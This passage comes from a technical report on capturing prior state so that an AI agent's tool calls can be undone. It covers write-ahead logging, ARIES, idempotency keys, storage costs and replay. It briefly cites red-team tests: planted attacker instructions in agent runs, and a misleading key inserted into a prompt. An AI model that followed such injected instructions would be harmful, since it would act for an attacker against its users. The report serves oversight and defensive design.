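The earlier Git example had a similar gap, because the soft reset did not restore the merge state. Without its markers for the pending merge, Git would record the next commit as an ordinary one rather than as a merge.

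A developer can't find every gap by comparing the restored record with the before-image. If the service never returned a field, it is missing from both, and the comparison succeeds. It is better to check the result another way, such as through the service's website or a full export. The test record should also be complex, with several pages of orders, an attachment, unusual permissions and a connection to another system, because a customer with only a name and a phone number will pass almost any undo test.

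### If the capture fails

A recorder also needs a rule for when a capture fails. Suppose the agent wants to delete a customer, and the read of the customer's record times out. Some recorders would log "capture failed" and let the call continue. The supervisor would then have only a command log for the deletion, which requires a before-image to reverse.

The specification that Waghmare and Sufi evaluated takes the opposite approach, called failing closed. It sorts actions into five classes by how far they can be reversed (a later section covers the classes), and it allows a team to treat an action as restorable if the team's software captures the prior state. The team must declare what the software will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The software must confirm the capture before each call. If it can't, the action returns to the class it would have had without the capture,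 and that class's usual policy applies. The record of each decision includes a reference to the capture, so a supervisor can find the before-image later.

When Waghmare and Sufi made the capture unavailable in tests with four files, none of the edits went ahead. In practice, a person could still approve an edit without a capture, knowing that it may be impossible to undo.

Their software checks that a confirmation exists, but it doesn't create the backup or find out what else the call might affect. The team therefore has to decide what "confirmed" means. At a minimum, it should mean that the recorder has received every page of any list, stored the data and read it back. If the service has working ETags, the recorder should also have the before-image's ETag and send it with the write.

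A command such as UPDATE with RETURNING provides the old values only after it has made the change. The recorder can still follow the rule by running the command in a transaction and committing only after it has stored the values. If it can't store them, it cancels the transaction and the database restores the rows.

A capture can also exist but be out of date. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened the same address. In all three browsers they tested, the final draft came back if the page had saved the text after every edit, but only the first edit came back if the page had saved only that one. A recorder that checked only whether a copy existed would have passed both pages.

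Confirming that a capture is complete matters more when the capture allows an agent to act without asking. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and found 59 calls that added text to a file. In 15 of them, a simulated capture would have made the change restorable and removed the need for approval. All 15 files could be restored exactly, but 14 of the calls came from runs in which the researchers had planted an attacker's instructions as a test. With an unconfirmed or incomplete capture, those calls would have skipped approval with no way to reverse the changes.

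The capture covers only the state that the team declared. A saved copy of a private file isn't enough to treat a call as restorable if the call also makes a payment, changes someone's access or sends the file to an outsider.

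## Storing the undo record first and surviving a crash

A recorder can capture the right before-image and still lose it, because its own computer may crash at any moment. To protect the call set_status(7, "closed") on an open record, the recorder goes through four steps. It captures the status "open", stores it on disk, sends the change to the service, and marks the undo record as confirmed when the service reports success. A crash can come after any of these steps:

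| Last step before the crash | Status of record 7 | Undo record on disk | What an undo does after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | open | None | Nothing needs undoing |
| Store | open | "open", unconfirmed | Writes "open" over "open", which is harmless |
| Change | closed | "open", unconfirmed | Restores "open" |
| Confirm | closed | "open", confirmed | Restores "open" |

Now suppose the recorder sends the change before it stores the undo record. A crash between these two steps leaves record 7 "closed" and destroys the only copy of "open", so nobody can undo the change. If the recorder stores the undo record first, a crash can at worst leave an undo record for a change that never happened. The write-ahead rule therefore requires a program to store the undo record safely before the change it describes can become permanent.

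Confirming too early causes a different error. If the recorder marks add_credit(7, 5) as confirmed and then crashes before sending it, an undo will subtract 5 that the agent never added.

To be stored safely, the undo record has to be on disk, not just in memory. Operating systems often hold a program's file writes in memory for a while, so the recorder has to request a write to disk and wait for it to finish before calling the service.

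### The write-ahead rule in databases

A database changes its pages in memory first and copies them to disk later, so its version of the rule concerns the order of disk writes. Mohan and colleagues state that under ARIES, the database may not overwrite the old version of a page on disk until at least the undo part of the page's log entries has reached stable storage, which survives a crash. The redo part must be there by the time the transaction commits.

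The database can check this with its log sequence numbers, the entry numbers that ARIES also stores on each page. According to the course notes of CS 186 Berkeley, the page may go to disk only if

page's number ≤ number of the last log entry on disk

If page 12 carries the number 51 and the log is on disk only up to entry 48, the database must write entries 49 to 51 to disk before it writes the page.

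A database could avoid the problem by keeping every changed page in memory until its transaction finished, but a long transaction might then fill the memory. Most databases instead write unfinished changes to disk when they need the space, and use the log if they have to undo them.

The database engine SQLite applies the rule to whole pages. Before it changes a page, SQLite copies the original content into a separate file called the rollback journal. If a crash interrupts the write to the database file, SQLite can reconstruct the original data from the journal. The journal starts with the original size of the database file, so SQLite can tell where the old data ended if the transaction added pages.

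When the undo and redo information doesn't fit into one log entry, Mohan and colleagues require the undo entry to be written first. Otherwise a crash could leave only the redo entry on disk, and the restarted database would repeat a change it couldn't undo. A recorder that keeps before-images in one file and commands in another should likewise write the before-image first.

Once the recorder sends a request to an online service, it can't hold back the change, so the undo record has to be on disk first.

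Some agent runtimes already write a log entry first, though it may not contain everything an undo needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a runtime that adds a PENDING entry before a tool runs and changes it to COMPLETED or FAILED afterwards. The entry holds the call and its arguments, but some compensating actions also need the call's output. If the runtime crashes after creating a customer but before recording the result, the log lacks the new customer's ID. The runtime also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool, so an undo would skip any tool that a developer forgot to cover.

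Each tool in *CoAgent* has a "prepare" part, which runs just before the change and saves whatever the tool's "reverse" script will need. For DROP DATABASE, it would save the database's structure and rows. The files go into a temporary directory, so anyone copying this design should check that the directory survives a restart.

### A crash in the middle of an undo

An undo is itself a series of changes, and a crash can interrupt it halfway. Suppose a transaction adds credit to three customers and then fails. ARIES starts to undo it, but the computer crashes twice along the way:

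| Log entry | Type | Change to credit | Next entry to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Update | Add 5 for customer 7 | None |
| 20 | Update | Add 20 for customer 8 | 10 |
| 30 | Update | Add 10 for customer 9 | 20 |
| 40 | Compensation for 30 | Subtract 10 for customer 9 | 20 |
| | *First crash* | | |
| 50 | Compensation for 20 | Subtract 20 for customer 8 | 10 |
| | *Second crash* | | |
| 60 | Compensation for 10 | Subtract 5 for customer 7 | None |

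ARIES works from the newest change to the oldest, though the order makes no difference for these three customers.

For each change it undoes, ARIES writes a compensation log record, which marks the change as undone and points to the next change to undo. ARIES copies this pointer from the entry it has just undone. Entry 30 pointed to entry 20, so the compensation record for entry 30 also points to entry 20.

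After the first crash, ARIES finds that the transaction's newest entry is 40. Because this is a compensation record, ARIES doesn't undo it but follows its pointer to entry 20. ARIES therefore doesn't undo entry 30 a second time, and customer 9 doesn't lose another 10. After the second crash, the newest entry is 50, which points to entry 10.

A crash can also happen between an undo step and its compensation record. ARIES makes both in memory and, under the write-ahead rule, writes the compensation record to disk before the changed page. If the record is missing after a restart, so is the subtraction, and ARIES performs it. If the record is on disk, the log sequence number stored on the page shows whether the subtraction also reached the disk.

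Under ARIES, undoing three changes produces exactly three compensation records, however often the computer crashes. Some older databases undid their compensation records as well. After the first crash, such a database would have added the 10 back for customer 9 and then subtracted it again, with a new log entry each time. According to Mohan and colleagues, these repeated undos caused severe problems for the databases' customers. Because ARIES limits the number of entries, a database can reserve enough log space to undo every running transaction.

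### Why ARIES repeats history first

When a database restarts, ARIES first reads the log to find the unfinished transactions and the pages that may be out of date. Then, as in the surname index, it repeats every missing change before it undoes the unfinished transactions. It repeats even the changes it will then undo, because skipping them can make a page's number misleading.

Suppose one page holds the credit of customers 7 and 8. In entry 20, a transaction that never finishes adds 5 for customer 7. In entry 30, another transaction adds 3 for customer 8 and commits. The computer crashes before either change reaches the disk. This is what happens if the database repeats only the committed change:

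| Step | Customer 7 | Customer 8 | Page's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| On disk after the crash | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Repeat entry 30 only | 100 | 203 | 30 |
| Undo entry 20 | 95 (error) | 203 | 40 |

The number 30 normally means that the page contains every change up to entry 30, so the database undoes entry 20 even though that entry's 5 was never added. ARIES repeats both changes, which gives 105 and 203, and then subtracts the 5 from 105 to get the correct 100.

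Undoing first doesn't solve the problem. If entry 20 had reached the disk but entry 30 had not, undoing entry 20 would raise the page's number to 40. The database would then treat entry 30 as already on the page, and customer 8 would lose the 3.

### When a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

An online service rarely gives its records a number that matches an entry in the recorder's log, and the service and the log can't share a transaction. If the log contains a call that got no reply, the call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished.

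*Nexus* (2026) tested a crash in this gap. An agent worked through six stages, each with an effect on an outside service. In each of six runs, the researchers replaced the agent's process after the service had committed the third stage but before the agent had recorded it. Without a journal (a log of completed stages), the agent repeated the first three stages in every run, producing 18 duplicates. With a journal, it detected that the third stage's result was unknown and paused until someone requested a retry. With both a journal and a service that recognised repeated requests, it finished without duplicates.

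### Comparing the current state with the images

A recorder can try to settle an unconfirmed call by reading the record again and comparing it with the before-image and the after-image. For set_status(7, "closed"), it can work out the after-image from the arguments before sending the call:

| Status now | Likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| closed (the after-image) | The call took effect | Someone else closed the record |
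| open (the before-image) | The call failed | The call is still running, the read is out of date, or someone reopened the record |
| disputed | Someone else changed the record | The agent's change may or may not have come first |

*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) uses such a check in CommitJIT, software for agents that operate programs through their screens. CommitJIT writes a PENDING entry to disk before each change. After a crash, it looks up the pending items on screen, skips those that went through and continues with the first that didn't.

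The comparison can't show whether the call ran if the before-image and after-image are identical. For example, if record 7 was already "closed", it will read "closed" either way. This doesn't matter for the status, but it does if the tool also emails the customer on each call.

A value that changed and then changed back is more dangerous. Suppose the call closes record 7, the recorder crashes, and a colleague reopens the record before the recorder restarts. The recorder then reads "open", treats the call as failed and sends it again, closing a record the colleague had reopened on purpose. A version tag from the service can show that the record changed in the meantime, but not who changed it.

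The check also has to cover every expected effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that exists but lacks the right amount. The paper's check can return "true", "false" or "unknown". After "unknown", it waits and looks again, because some services are slow to show a change that has already taken effect.

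No comparison can identify a request that is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this for any method that relies only on reading the state. If the first request never ran, the agent must eventually send another to finish the task. The agent will also send another if the first is still on its way at that point, because it has seen the same evidence, and the change will then happen twice.

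Li also tested agents on simulated services. When a change had taken effect but the reply was missing, six leading models duplicated the change in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked first. The rate rose to 56% when the request was still on its way.

Waiting before the check helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents performed every action exactly once in 43% of cases when the assumed limit was 60 seconds, and in 99% when it was 120 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents did so in only 84% of cases even with an assumed limit of one hour, and the average task took 50 minutes.

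A recorder should therefore keep its undo record even if the status still reads "open" after a timeout. If it discards the undo record and the request arrives a minute later, record 7 changes to "closed" with no before-image to restore it from. Running the undo early doesn't help, because it writes "open" over "open" and the late request then closes record 7.

A conditional write can make a retry safe. If the original call included the version tag "a1", the recorder can send it again with the same tag. Whichever copy arrives first changes the tag, and the service rejects the other. This works only if the service checks tags and never reuses one for the same record.

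The network can also deliver a single request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success, but add_credit(7, 5) has raised the credit from 100 to 110. An undo that subtracts 5 would leave 105. The after-image is useful here because the recorder can compare it with the expected value of 105 and report the mismatch.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique string that a program attaches to a request so that the service can recognise repeats. The service carries out each key's request at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The recorder stores the key in its log before sending the call:

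```
pending   add_credit(7, 5)   before: 100   key: k381
```

If the recorder crashes or receives no reply, it sends the same call with the key k381 until the service answers. If the first request took effect, the repeat adds nothing. If the first request is still on its way, whichever copy arrives first adds the 5 and the other has no effect.

In Li's tests, agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times without producing a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. In two cases an agent invented a new key for the retry, and both led to duplicates.

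The wrapper should choose the key rather than leave it to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and asked it what to do after a timeout. Luna reused the key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid one in only 10 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly.

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. A recorder that does this should compute the key once and store it. If it computes the key again after a restart, the time may fall into the next interval and produce a different key. Two intentional additions of 5 within one interval could also get the same key, and the service would then ignore the second. A random key for each intended call avoids both problems.

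Keys work only if the service supports them, and often only for a limited time. Under the rules Liu and colleagues gave their models, the service stored a key for 24 hours, and a repeated call had to have the same content. If a recorder crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday, such a service would treat the old key as new.

The undo also needs its own key. If the recorder stores a key for "subtract 5" before sending it, the subtraction can't happen twice, even if a crash interrupts the undo. The log entry and the key then together serve much of the purpose of a compensation log record.

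Keys also let the recorder undo an addition whose outcome is unknown. The recorder first repeats add_credit(7, 5) with its original key until the service confirms it, then subtracts 5 with the second key. Like ARIES, it makes sure the change is present before undoing it. Repeating the call is a poor choice if it also emails the customer, because the repeat might send an email that would otherwise never have gone out.

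### The order of events in Planarian and LogAct

Planarian, the runtime with a database proxy, follows the write-ahead rule for the data but not for its undo log. The copied rows and the agent's change belong to one database transaction, so a crash leaves both or neither. But as Guo and colleagues describe it, the proxy adds the compensating action to its undo log only after the request has succeeded. If the proxy crashes between these two steps, the undo log has no entry for the call, and a later rollback would leave the change in place.

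The missing entry can also interfere with undoing other calls. Suppose the agent adds customer 13 and then an order for that customer, and the proxy crashes before logging the order. The rollback tries to delete customer 13 but not the order. The database then either blocks the deletion or keeps an order without a customer, depending on its rules.

The copied rows could still allow a repair if nobody has deleted them and someone can match them to the call. A safer design would first write a pending entry with a unique number to the undo log, then store the same number next to the copied rows in the database transaction. After a crash, the proxy would wait for any unfinished transaction to end and then look for the number, which would be there if and only if the change took effect. This test works even when the before-image and after-image are identical. Guo and colleagues didn't test a crash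 of the proxy.

LogAct, an agent design from Meta, writes to its log before it acts. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, divide each action into these steps:

1. The model proposes an action, and the software adds it to the log as an "intention".
2. Separate programs called voters check the intention and log their votes.
3. Another program logs a decision to commit or abort.
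4. If the decision is to commit, the "executor" carries out the action and logs the result.

How well the log survives a crash depends on where it is stored. One version keeps it only in memory, another keeps it in SQLite, where it survives a computer restart, and a third keeps it on remote machines.

The order is right, but the recorded intention is a command or a piece of code, without a before-image. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that agents' actions can be arbitrary programs with no predefined undo. A restarted executor therefore reports the restart in the log instead of repeating its last action. The model then proposes new actions to find out what happened and to finish or reverse the work, and these also go through the voters. The team also has to either stop the old executor, in case it only appeared to have crashed, or use services that tolerate repeated calls.

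In one test, an agent was computing checksums for 2,000 folders, and the researchers stopped it after 1,184 because it was too slow. A second agent read the logged intentions, counted the lines in the output file and processed the remaining 816 folders. This worked because the output file showed how far the first agent had got and the task didn't overwrite anything. If the first agent had been replacing 2,000 settings, the second could have found the new values and continued, but neither the log nor the files would have contained the old ones. To make such a task reversible, the software would have to log each old setting before the executor starts.

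## What capturing prior state costs and how to reduce it

Capturing a before-image can take an extra read, some storage space and a wait for the disk. Databases that handle thousands of transactions a second have good reason to avoid this overhead, and some log only commands. An agent may make one change every few seconds, so the overhead usually matters much less when recording its changes.

### Two kinds of log in one database

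*Recovery Algorithms for In-memory OLTP Databases* (Malviya, 2012) compares a command log with an ARIES-style log in VoltDB, an in-memory database. Applications register procedures with VoltDB in advance and call them by name, much as an agent calls tools. The command log has one entry per transaction, with the procedure's name and arguments. The ARIES-style log has one entry per changed row, with the row's key and its values before and after the change.

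Both logs are for repeating transactions after a crash. VoltDB loads its latest saved copy of the data, then either reruns the logged commands or writes the logged values (the next section covers replay).

Malviya used two standard workloads. Voter simulates a phone vote, and each transaction adds one short row. TPC-C simulates a company that takes orders, and some of its transactions change ten or more rows in a single table.

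| | Voter | TPC-C |
|---|---|---|
| Command log entry | 55 bytes per transaction | 50 to 170 bytes per transaction |
| ARIES-style entry | 81 bytes per row | 70 to 240 bytes per row |
| Data logged per transaction, ARIES-style against command log | 1.5 times as much | About 10 times as much |
| Peak throughput with the ARIES-style log, against the command log | About 15% lower | About 34% lower |
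| Recovery speed with the ARIES-style log, against the command log | About 5 times as fast | About 1.5 times as fast |

With the command log, VoltDB was almost as fast as with no log at all.

The amount of data explains only part of the gap. Malviya also cut the ARIES-style log to at most 50 or 100 bytes per transaction, which made it useless for recovery but similar in size to the command log. Throughput rose only slightly, so the processor time needed to build the entries caused much of the slowdown.

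Later designs have reduced this overhead. *Rethinking Logging, Checkpoints, and Recovery for High-Performance Storage Engines*, by Haubenschild, Sauer and colleagues, describes one whose log entries still contain both before- and after-images. Its logging takes about 15,000 processor instructions per TPC-C transaction, compared with over 200,000 in Shore, an older system.

### The undo log that VoltDB kept anyway

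Before-images don't account for all of the 34%. The ARIES-style log also lowered throughput by 15% on Voter, where a transaction only adds a row and so has no before-image.

The command-logging version of VoltDB also kept an undo log, because a transaction can fail halfway and its changes must then be reversed. This log held compensating actions in memory, and VoltDB discarded it as soon as the transaction ended. So even a database that relies on commands to repeat its work needs additional information to reverse it.

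Malviya pointed out that VoltDB could leave the before-images out of its ARIES-style log, which would nearly halve the size of the entries. VoltDB runs one transaction at a time on each part of the database, so a crash interrupts at most one transaction per part, and the recovery program can skip it instead of undoing it. The smaller log is enough to recover from a crash, but a supervisor who wants to reopen record 7 the next day would need the before-images.

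### Mixing the two logs

Recovery from a command log is especially slow when a database is spread over several computers. Suppose a transaction doubles A and stores the result in B. To repeat it, the database needs the right value of A, which may come from an earlier transaction on another computer. If the log instead contains the new value of B, the database can write it without looking up A.

In *Adaptive Logging*, Yao, Agrawal and colleagues combined command logging with ARIES-style logging in H-Store, the research database on which VoltDB's design is based. Their software writes a short command entry for most transactions and an ARIES-style entry for those on which many others depend. The user sets a limit on the extra disk writing. In their small example, recovering a failed computer requires repeating five transactions, or only three if the other two have ARIES-style entries.

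In a larger test, one of eight computers failed after they had committed about 240,000 transactions, a quarter of which involved more than one computer. Plain command logging had to repeat every transaction. With ARIES-style entries for every one that involved several computers, the database repeated only about 36,000. Adaptive logging recovered up to ten times as fast as command logging. On TPC-C, when fewer than 30% of transactions involved several computers, it still handled about 1.4 times as many transactions as ARIES-style logging. Plain ARIES-style logging did best overall only when failures were very frequent, such as one every five minutes.

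An agent's recorder can also mix the two kinds of record, but it needs a different rule for choosing between them. Yao and colleagues pick the transactions that would slow down replay. A recorder should capture prior state for calls that can't be undone from their arguments alone, whether or not anything later depends on them.

### Why a slow agent hardly notices

VoltDB ran about 4,000 TPC-C transactions a second on each processor core, or one every 0.25 milliseconds. With an ARIES-style log, it ran at 66% of that speed, or one about every 0.38 milliseconds. The log therefore added roughly an eighth of a millisecond to each transaction. That increased VoltDB's transaction time by about half, but it would add about 0.0025% to an agent step that takes five seconds.

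Malviya tested slower transactions by adding calculations to each one without changing the logging. With 1 millisecond of extra work, the ARIES-style log lowered throughput by less than 5% on Voter and by about 12% on TPC-C. With 10 milliseconds, the difference was about 1% on Voter and less than 2% on TPC-C. Recovery from the command log became far slower because the database had to repeat the added calculations.

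An agent's recorder often has to fetch the before-image over a network, which takes much longer than an eighth of a millisecond. Guo and colleagues measured a more relevant case, Planarian's database proxy. In the 50 database tasks mentioned earlier, the SQL it added made a request and its reply take 30% longer, but lengthened the whole task by less than 0.3%. These figures imply that database requests made up only about 1% of the task time, since 30% of 1% is 0.3%. Most of the rest was waiting for the model.

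Planarian's total overhead of 3% therefore came mainly from taking a snapshot of the agent's files and running programs after each request, and from rolling back both the agent's environment and the database. Planarian tries to take snapshots while the model is generating its next answer, so that they don't cause a delay. This didn't always work because the agent sometimes sent several requests in a row.

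Reading the prior state adds proportionally more time to a step when the model is faster. An extra read of 100 milliseconds adds 2% to a step that takes five seconds, but 20% if a faster model cuts the step to half a second.

### When the cost returns

The time spent capturing prior state is no longer small compared with the model's response time when one decision by the model leads to many changes. An agent may write a short script that updates 10,000 records without calling the model again. The script runs as fast as the service allows, so an extra read before each write can double its running time.

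Many slow agents can also keep one database busy. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents and each changes a record every five seconds. The database then receives 1,000 writes a second. A separate read before each write doubles that to 2,000 requests a second. If the database can handle only 1,500, all the agents have to wait.

Locking a record while the recorder captures and stores its old value can delay other changes to that record. If each lock lasts 20 milliseconds, at most 50 calls a second can change the record. That is plenty for one customer's status, but perhaps too few for a total that every agent updates.

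Online services also limit how many requests a client may send, and the recorder's reads usually count towards the same limit as the agent's writes.

### An estimate for 10,000 records

Suppose an agent has to set 10,000 customer records to "closed", and each record is 4 KB (4,096 bytes). Assume that an undo record needs 50 bytes for the customer's ID, the time and the call number, and that the old status takes 10 bytes.

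| Stored for each customer | Bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Old status only | 60 | 0.6 MB |
| Whole before-image | 4,146 | 41.5 MB |
| Whole before-image and after-image | 8,242 | 82.4 MB |

Any of these would fit on a phone, so storage is a poor reason to skip the capture for a single job. If the agent did a job like this every day for a year, the full before-images would total about 15 GB and the old statuses about 0.2 GB.

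The requests are a bigger problem. If the service accepts 10 requests a second and each write changes one record, the 10,000 writes alone take 1,000 seconds.

| Source of the old values | Extra requests | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The response to each write | 0 | 16 min 40 s |
| A list of 100 records per read | 100 | 16 min 50 s |
| A separate read for each record | 10,000 | 33 min 20 s |

Reading 100 records at a time adds very little overhead, but it leaves a longer gap between the capture and the change. The agent changes the last record in each batch about ten seconds after the recorder reads it, and the average gap is about five seconds. If other people change each record every ten minutes on average, as in the earlier example, around 80 of the 10,000 before-images will be out of date. Reading each record separately, immediately before writing to it, shortens the gap to about a tenth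 of a second, and only one or two before-images would be out of date.

If the list includes a version tag for each record and the service checks those tags, the recorder can make each write conditional on its tag and reread only the 80 or so records that changed.

The undo needs requests too. Writing back 10,000 old statuses takes another 1,000 seconds, and checking each record first with a separate read doubles that. A daily limit can delay the undo longer. If the service allows 15,000 requests a day, the agent's 10,000 writes leave 5,000 for the undo, so half of the customers would still be marked closed until the next day. A team could reserve part of the quota for the undo or split the agent's job over several days.

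If the agent can send SQL to the database, a single UPDATE with RETURNING replaces all these requests. The amount of data still matters a little, because over a 100 Mbps connection 41.5 MB takes about three seconds and 0.6 MB about a twentieth of a second.

Writing undo records to disk also adds delay. If each write takes 5 milliseconds, writing 10,000 records one at a time takes 50 seconds, and writing them in groups of 100 takes half a second. VoltDB also groups its writes, collecting log entries for a few milliseconds before each one. The recorder must still wait for a group to reach the disk before it sends any of the calls those records cover.

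### Row-image settings that remove the old values

Some databases already write before-images to a log, but a setting that saves space can remove the values an undo needs. MySQL has a row-based binary log like MariaDB's, and by default it stores every column of an updated row in both the before-image and the after-image. The "minimal" setting logs only what another server needs to copy the change, which is enough columns to find the row, plus the new values.

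For set_status(7, "closed"), the minimal before-image is the number 7 and the after-image is "closed". MySQL calls the 7 a before-image even though it doesn't include the old status. The two images therefore provide no more information for an undo than the command log does.

The "noblob" setting leaves out long text and binary columns that are not needed to identify the row or have not changed. Suppose each 4 KB customer record includes 3,600 bytes of notes. Ignoring the fixed part of each entry, changing the status of 10,000 customers would produce roughly these amounts of data:

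| Setting | Before-image | After-image | Total | What an undo can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | All columns | All columns | 82 MB | Everything |
| FULL_NODUP | All columns | Status | 41 MB | Everything |
| noblob | All except the notes | All except the notes | 10 MB | The status, but not deleted or rewritten notes |
| minimal | ID | Status | 0.1 MB | Nothing |

MariaDB's FULL_NODUP format saves space, and flashback also accepts it, but MySQL does not offer it. MariaDB's *FULL_NODUP mode for binlog_row_image* explains that the format keeps all the data that "full" keeps, so it is the obvious way to save space for anyone who wants to undo updates.

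The noblob setting is easy to misjudge because an undo works as long as the agent changes only statuses. If the agent later deletes a customer, the log has no copy of that customer's notes. If the agent rewrites the notes, the log contains only the new text.

Percona's *binlog row image* warns that the minimal setting omits data needed to recover from human mistakes, and this applies equally to an agent's mistakes. MySQL also lets a user with sufficient privileges change the setting for a single session, even during a transaction. A recorder that depends on the binary log should therefore check the setting in the agent's session.

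MySQL has another option for JSON, a text format for structured data. This option logs only the modified parts of a JSON document in the after-image. With full row images, the before-image still contains the whole old document. MySQL's manual suggests combining the option with noblob or minimal to save the most space. That is reasonable for copying data to another server, but it leaves the old document out of the log.

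Compression is safer because it loses no data. MySQL can compress the transactions in its binary log, but this takes some processor time and is off by default.

Running the undo can also take more memory than planned. MariaDB keeps the reversed changes in memory while it prepares a flashback. That should be manageable for the 10,000 customers above, but for 10 million records of the same size, full images would come to about 82 GB.

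### Storing only the changed fields

Malviya found that logging only the changed columns made TPC-C log entries much smaller. A database can do this easily because it can identify which columns an update changes. A recorder outside the service may be unable to identify them until the call has finished, but the write-ahead rule requires it to store the undo record before then.

The recorder can store the whole record, make the change, read the record again and delete the unchanged fields from its copy. In the estimate above, this would reduce the stored data from 41.5 MB to 0.6 MB. It would also take 10,000 more reads, or another 1,000 seconds, unless the response to each write included the new record. If a colleague edits the phone number between the two reads, the recorder will log that edit as one of the agent's changes. Since 41 MB costs almost nothing to store, keeping the whole record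 is usually the better choice when requests are limited.

### Avoiding repeated copies

Deduplication means storing identical data only once. The recorder calculates a short fingerprint of each before-image, and if the fingerprint matches data it already has, it stores a reference instead of another copy. If an agent switches a 1 MB settings file back and forth between two versions 50 times, the recorder needs 2 MB instead of 50 MB.

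Storing identical data only once would save little for 10,000 customer records with different names and notes. It also means one damaged copy can ruin many undo records. When the recorder deletes an old undo record, it has to check whether any other record still refers to the same data.

Copy-on-write storage doesn't copy data until something changes it. When a program changes part of a file, the storage system writes the new version to a different place and keeps the old one for as long as a snapshot needs it. Planarian uses the ZFS file system this way, so taking a snapshot of the agent's files copies no file contents. For running programs, Planarian saves only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot.

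Guo and colleagues compared this with making a full copy after every tool call:

| Tasks | Added time with Planarian | Added time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| System administration | 1% | 20% |
| Building and configuring software | Less than 3% | 59% |

A copy-on-write snapshot still uses space for the old version of any data that changes. If an agent rewrites 1 GB of a 50 GB directory, the snapshot keeps about 1 GB of old data. Deleting a large file frees no space until someone also deletes the snapshots that contain it. A team can use copy-on-write only for storage it controls, which excludes the records of most online services.

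### Capturing fewer calls

A call doesn't need a before-image if it only reads data, or if its arguments and response are enough to undo it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls in a day, of which 800 are searches, 50 create records, 30 add to a customer's credit, and 120 overwrite or delete something. Only the last 120 need a before-image if the responses include the new records' IDs and the service doesn't cap credit.

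This saving depends on the developer's classification staying correct. If the service introduces a cap on credit next month, some of the undos will be wrong. Reading the old credit before all 30 of the day's additions would take only three seconds in total, at 100 milliseconds per read. A team should probably do these reads unless it is close to its request limit, and keep the stricter rule for bulk jobs.

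### Deleting old undo records

VoltDB keeps each undo log record only until its transaction ends. An agent's recorder has to keep its records longer, until somebody is likely to have noticed a mistake. If an accountant checks the customer records once a month, a mistake made just after one check may go unnoticed until the next, so a 30-day limit is too short. Sixty days would leave time to investigate. For the daily job above, sixty days of records would take about 2.5 GB if the recorder saves whole before-images, or 36 MB if it saves only the old statuses.

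A limit on total size is riskier than a limit on age, because a single large mistake can produce more undo records than the limit allows. Suppose the recorder keeps at most 200 MB and deletes the oldest records first. If an agent wrongly changes 100,000 customers, the full before-images take up about 415 MB, so the recorder has deleted more than half of them by the time the job ends. Stopping the job when the space runs out would be better.

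The recorder should also keep any undo record whose call is still unconfirmed, regardless of the record's age. If it saves space by storing some before-images as differences from earlier ones, it must rebuild any that depend on an earlier image before deleting that image.

Keeping before-images forever creates a privacy problem, because they contain whatever the agent deleted. If a customer asks a company to erase her data, the recorder may still hold her address and notes. A team can delete the before-images after 60 days and keep the command log for longer. The team may need to delete the log after 60 days too if the logged arguments include personal data.

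## Restoring a snapshot and replaying the commands

If a team has no before-images but still has the command log and a snapshot from before the mistake, it can restore the snapshot and rerun every logged command except the bad one. This is the strongest argument for keeping a command log, because the log doesn't have to contain the values that the mistake overwrote.

### Leaving out the third of five commands

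Suppose the customer service makes a snapshot at midnight, when record 7 is "pending" with a credit of 100. Five commands follow, and the agent meant the third for a different customer:

| Command | Record 7 originally | Record 7 in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | pending, 100 | pending, 100 |
| 1. set_status(7, "open") | open, 100 | open, 100 |
| 2. add_credit(7, 20) | open, 120 | open, 120 |
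| 3. set_status(7, "closed") | closed, 120 | Left out |
| 4. add_credit(7, 5) | closed, 125 | open, 125 |
| 5. set_status(8, "closed") | closed, 125 | open, 125 |

The result is correct. Restoring the snapshot alone would have left the record "pending" and lost the 25 added to its credit.

Now suppose that on another day customer 7 starts with a credit of 100 and customer 8 with 40, and that the third command is again a mistake:

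1. add_credit(7, 20)
2. set_status(8, "open")
3. add_credit(7, 50)
4. set_credit(8, 170)
5. flag_above(150)

To give customer 8 the same credit as customer 7, the agent read customer 7's credit after command 3 and put that value, 170, into command 4. Command 5 flags every customer with a credit above 150 for review.

| | Customer 7 | Customer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Originally | 170, flagged | 170, flagged |
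| Replay without command 3 | 120, not flagged | 170, flagged (error) |
| Correct result | 120, not flagged | 120, not flagged |

For customer 7, the replay works better than an inverse operation. Subtracting 50 would have corrected the credit but left the flag, whereas the replay runs command 5 again on the corrected credit. For customer 8, the replay sets the wrong credit, because the 170 came from the mistake and is now a fixed argument. If the agent had called copy_credit(7, 8) instead, the service would have copied the corrected credit of 120 during the replay.

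A replay corrects the consequences that the service computes from its own data, but not those that depended on a decision by the agent or a person. Somebody has to check the later commands for such decisions, which is easier if the log also records what the agent read before each call.

### Replay in existing databases

Some databases already support this kind of undo. MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions* shows how to recover from the accidental deletion of a table called "cats", a change that MariaDB's flashback can't reverse. The administrator restores the last full backup, which covers the log up to position 155. The DROP TABLE command takes up positions 232 to 355, so the administrator replays the log from 155 to 232 and then from 355 onward. The manual advises against selecting the entries by time, because this is more likely to miss some.

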